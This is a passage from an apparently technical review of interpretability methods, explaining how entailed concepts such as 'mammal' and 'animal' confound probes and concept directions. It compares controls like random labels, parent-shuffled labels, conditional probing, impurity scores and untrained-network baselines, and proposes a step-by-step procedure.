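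In practice, researchers have to estimate a concept's direction from labels, and correlated labels distort the estimate. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that a probe is likely to use correlated features even if the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction can then leave part of the concept behind while damaging something else, and in the worst case it destroys everything the model needs for its main task.

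If two concepts are only correlated, collecting more examples of the rare combinations reduces the distortion. There are no mammals that are not animals to collect, but a researcher can train the mammal probe on animals alone. In the example, dog and trout have the same dot product with the animal vector, so within the plane of the two concepts they differ only along the direction "mammal minus animal". Removing that direction would erase "mammal" and leave "animal" intact.

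## Which controls separate logic from learned structure

Training a "mammal" probe only on animals stops it from scoring well merely by detecting animals. Researchers designed most other controls for probes and concept models to address different confounds, such as memorised words. The animal detector from the thousand-word list is a useful test of whether these controls also work for entailed concepts. It scores every animal 1 and everything else 0, and has an AUC of 0.895 for "mammal" as a result.

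### Random labels

A probe can fit its training examples perfectly without finding a concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes for 148 kinds of object, and every probe separated its training pictures without error. But each training set had 100 pictures, and the activations had far more dimensions than that, so a linear probe could almost certainly have separated any 50 of the pictures from the other 50.

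Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this capacity. One of their tasks was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the matching control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, with the same overall frequencies as the real tags, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. They then defined

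selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden-layer probe's slightly higher accuracy may therefore reflect a greater ability to memorise.

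The control task keeps the inputs, the label frequencies and the rule that each word has one label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the one-label rule because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control. Random labels may also fail to isolate what the probe contributes. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe in the study, but another test indicated the opposite. Under the formal condition in *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024), a valid baseline's labels must be at least as easy to probe as the real ones. Random labels can be harder, so some selectivity may only reflect that difference.

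The main problem with using random labels as a control for entailed concepts is that the labels are independent. If a researcher draws random labels for "mammal" and "animal" separately, the expected correlation between the two sets is 0, compared with 0.40 for the real labels. The control removes the relation between the concepts along with their meaning, so any effect of the relation looks like something the network learned.

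The control also fails to rule out the animal detector. Each word appears only once in the list, so memorising the training words does not help with held-out words, and the control probe's expected AUC is 0.5. The animal detector's selectivity, measured in AUC, is 0.895 − 0.5 = 0.395, not far below the 0.5 of a perfect mammal probe. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but the animal detector has high selectivity without encoding whether a word names a mammal.

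### Holding the parent fixed

A better control shuffles the labels without breaking the known relation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a different confound. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUC margin of about 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B.

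The control can use the parent concept instead of position. A researcher would shuffle the "mammal" labels among the 250 animals and leave the other 750 words labeled as non-mammals. A probe trained on these labels can learn only to detect animals, so its expected AUC is 0.895. An animal detector then has a selectivity of 0, and a perfect mammal probe has a selectivity of 0.105.

Conditional probing holds the parent fixed in another way. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, wanted to measure what a representation φ(X) adds to a baseline B, such as word embeddings that ignore context. The usual method trains one probe on each and subtracts the scores. That undervalues a representation that encodes only the exceptions, such as the cases where "love" is a verb. They instead give the baseline to both probes:

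conditional performance = Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The brackets mean the two vectors are joined end to end, and the zeros fill the space where the representation would be. In ELMo, the usual subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the word embeddings and the second layer 0.16 bits. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half the gap between the layers came from information that the embeddings already supplied.

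For the mammal probe, B can be the "animal" label itself. The uncertainty about whether a word names a mammal is 0.286 bits, and knowing whether it names an animal reduces this to 0.180 bits. The animal detector adds nothing to the label, so its conditional score is 0, while a perfect mammal probe scores 0.180. But this control removes only what the researcher puts into B. A probe that detects fur would still score well, because fur distinguishes most mammals from other animals.

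### Subtracting what the true labels share

Research on concept bottleneck models has produced a control that deals with related labels directly. These networks first predict a set of named concepts and then base their final answer on those predictions. A prediction is impure if it carries information about other concepts that its own label does not. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, measure this with a table π whose entry (i, j) is the AUC for predicting the true label of concept j from the representation of concept i. They make a second table by predicting each label from the other true labels, and compare the two:

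oracle impurity score = 2 × ‖π(learned, true) − π(true, true)‖ / k,

where k is the number of concepts and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

They tested it on artificial representations of five correlated concepts. In the pure version, a present concept had a random value between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one had a value between 0 and 0.05. In the impure version, the exact position within these ranges also encoded the other four concepts. In both versions, each concept could be identified perfectly from its own value, but the impurity score rose from 4.7 per cent in the pure version to 22.6 per cent in the impure one. Four standard measures of how well representations separate concepts barely changed.

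On the thousand-word list, the true "animal" label predicts "mammal" with an AUC of 0.895, and the true "mammal" label predicts "animal" with an AUC of 0.6. Faithful representations of both concepts reproduce these values, so their impurity score is 0. If the baseline were 0.5 for every pair of different concepts, they would score 0.41. If the animal detector is used as the mammal representation, its AUC is 0.105 lower than the true "mammal" label's for predicting "mammal" and 0.4 higher for predicting "animal", so the impurity score is √(0.105² + 0.4²), or 0.41.

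The companion niche impurity score lacks this correction. It measures how well representations only weakly correlated with a concept predict that concept, averaged over different thresholds for "weakly". *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) interprets 0.5 as no impurity. But above a threshold of 0.40, "animal" counts as weakly correlated with "mammal" and still predicts it, so even a faithful pair could score about 0.65. The pure representation in the five-concept experiment scored 0.66.

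Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, apply the same subtraction to mutual information, the number of bits one variable provides about another. Their interconcept leakage score is based on the information that learned concepts share beyond what their true labels share. They report that their leakage scores are better than either impurity score at predicting how models respond to corrected concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the interconcept score to four kinds of concept model and found values from 0.0000 to 0.0414, though with only one training run for each kind.

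| Measure | Animal detector | Perfect mammal probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on the whole list | 0.895 | 1 |
| Selectivity against random labels | 0.395 | 0.5 |
| Selectivity against labels shuffled among animals | 0 | 0.105 |
| Conditional performance, given the animal label | 0 bits | 0.180 bits |
| Oracle impurity, with a perfect animal probe | 0.41 | 0 |
| Excess information shared with "animal" | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |

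Every measure below the second row exposes the animal detector. The last two measures cover only the concepts on the researcher's list and do not show which part of the input a prediction uses. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that both impurity scores failed to distinguish image models whose concept predictions depended heavily on the wrong region from models whose predictions did not.

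### Untrained networks

Comparing a trained network with randomly initialised copies tests whether training matters at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on B random networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but they did not differ significantly at any layer from probes on 100 random versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech differed significantly from those on the random versions only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the input words and survives a pass through random layers.

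A third experiment shows how to separate the two sources. Researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, then repeated the test with the trained embeddings kept and only the later layers randomised. Probes explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location from the embeddings alone and about 38 per cent after the random layers. Probes on the trained model's last layers did significantly better, so those layers had added to what the embeddings contained.

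Testing on an untrained network preserves the entailment between "mammal" and "animal", which random labels would remove. The entailment therefore still forces a cosine of about 0.40 between the two concept directions if each word has its own random vector.

Untrained networks also differ from one another. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) compares how well trained and untrained vision networks predict activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and finds that which kind predicts better depends on how researchers set the untrained network's normalisation.

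*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that many SAEs trained on random networks had reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a complementary baseline that uses a trained network but freezes the SAE's encoder or decoder at random values. Researchers who find a hierarchy among latents could use this baseline to check how much of the hierarchy depends on the directions the SAE learned.

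### Several controls at once

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, show how researchers combine controls today. They asked when, during training, the prediction loss is most sensitive to the directions that encode a concept. They took these directions from a probe's weights and measured the share π of the loss gradients' squared length that lay along them. A random set of k directions in d dimensions would capture k/d on average, so they computed

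engagement = log₂[π / (k/d)],

Concept Energy = engagement for the real labels − engagement for the control labels.

The subtraction corrects for poorly fitted probes. When the researchers trained part-of-speech probes on between 1/4 and 1/64 of the data, peak engagement rose to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its original value, but peak Concept Energy stayed between 0.98 and 1.14 times its original value. They also used a demanding baseline for a probe that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. A classifier that saw only the last word before the verb was right 84.7 per cent of the time, so the probe's 93 per cent is less impressive than a comparison with always guessing the more common answer (66.9 per cent) would suggest.

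However, the control labels are still random for each word, so Concept Energy would not detect entailment. Suppose that all the gradients lay along an "animal" direction in 2,048 dimensions. A "mammal" direction with a cosine of 0.40 to it would capture 0.40², or 16 per cent, of their squared length, over 300 times the share for a random direction. A direction from random labels would capture almost none, so "mammal" would have high Concept Energy even if the loss were sensitive only to "animal".

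Some of the study's twelve concepts are related by definition. They include a word's log-probability, its log-probability given the previous word, and pointwise mutual information, which by its standard definition is the second minus the first. If a researcher fits probes for all three by least squares to the same activations, the third probe's weights equal the second's minus the first's. Wang and colleagues report that Concept Energy peaked before decodability improved fastest for 11 of 12 concepts in one model and 9 of 12 in the other, but these are not 12 independent tests.

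### A procedure for entailed concepts

The following procedure combines published controls but is not an established protocol. Suppose a study of the thousand-word list reports a cosine of 0.60 between its difference-of-means vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and an AUC of 0.95 for its mammal probe.

1. List the entailments. The list should include relations that follow from others, and the researcher should check the word lists for exceptions. This step excludes no explanation, but it identifies the comparisons that more data cannot balance.

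2. Compute the forced values. The labels alone give a cosine of 0.40, and detecting animals gives an AUC of 0.895. The reported values are higher, so neither the label correlation nor perfect detection of animals fully explains them.

3. Run a baseline that keeps the label logic. The shuffled control does this, provided that the researcher repeats every step of the analysis on it, including any whitening. If none of 100 shuffles reaches 0.60, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. This excludes the combination of set inclusion and the estimation method. Repeating the analysis on untrained networks also tests whether shared word pieces could produce the result.

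4. Estimate the parent and child from separate examples. The animal vector should come from the 200 animals that are not mammals. The negative examples need separating too, because using the same 750 non-animals for both vectors would force a cosine of about 0.11. With 375 different non-animals for each, the forced value is 0. Any clear similarity that remains cannot come from shared examples, and it excludes a parent that is only an average of unrelated children.

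5. Test the child only within the parent. If the mammal probe separates mammals from non-animals perfectly, an AUC of 0.95 on the whole list implies only 0.76 among animals. A result clearly above 0.5 there excludes the animal detector. The probe could still rely on a cue such as fur, which calls for counterexamples. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning, and this activated 45 to 90 per cent of the latents that a standard method had selected as "reasoning features". A similar test could add "fur" to a sentence about a trout.

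6. Match frequency and family size. The comparison groups should contain 50 words that are as common as the mammals and split into as many tokens. A study of many families should compare each one with random families that have the same number of children. This excludes explanations based on rare words or small families. To test co-occurrence, the researcher can add groups of words that often appear together but are not the same kind of thing, such as "cow", "barn" and "tractor". If these groups give equally high similarities, co-occurrence is enough to explain the result.

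7. Intervene in a middle layer, and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length. Steering away from "animal" should remove mammals, but steering away from "mammal" should leave other animals mostly unaffected. This pattern would exclude the possibility that the information is present but unused. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran a simpler test with a "dog" direction in an image classifier that recognises 117 breeds. A small step in that direction raised the probability of a breed about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for most other classes. Several late layers showed no clear effect, which the researchers attribute to poorly aligned directions rather than a failure to separate the concept.

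The forced result and the suitable control vary with the relation. The figures below again come from the thousand-word list:

| Relation | Forced result | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Subset (mammal, animal) | label correlation of 0.40; AUC of 0.895 from detecting the parent | shuffle embeddings but keep the word lists; estimate the parent without the child; test the child within the parent |
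| Negation (animal, non-animal) | label correlation of −1; difference-of-means vectors that point in opposite directions | train on affirmative statements and test on negated ones; compare with a classifier that sees only the wording |
| Exclusive siblings (mammal, bird) | label correlation of −0.05; a cosine of up to about 0.5 if both vectors use one small set of negatives | use separate negatives; compare with groups matched for frequency and co-occurrence |
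| Full hierarchy (poodle, dog, mammal, animal) | right angles between successive steps; scores that depend on the number of children | leave each child out of its parent; randomise siblings within families of the same size; intervene at each level |
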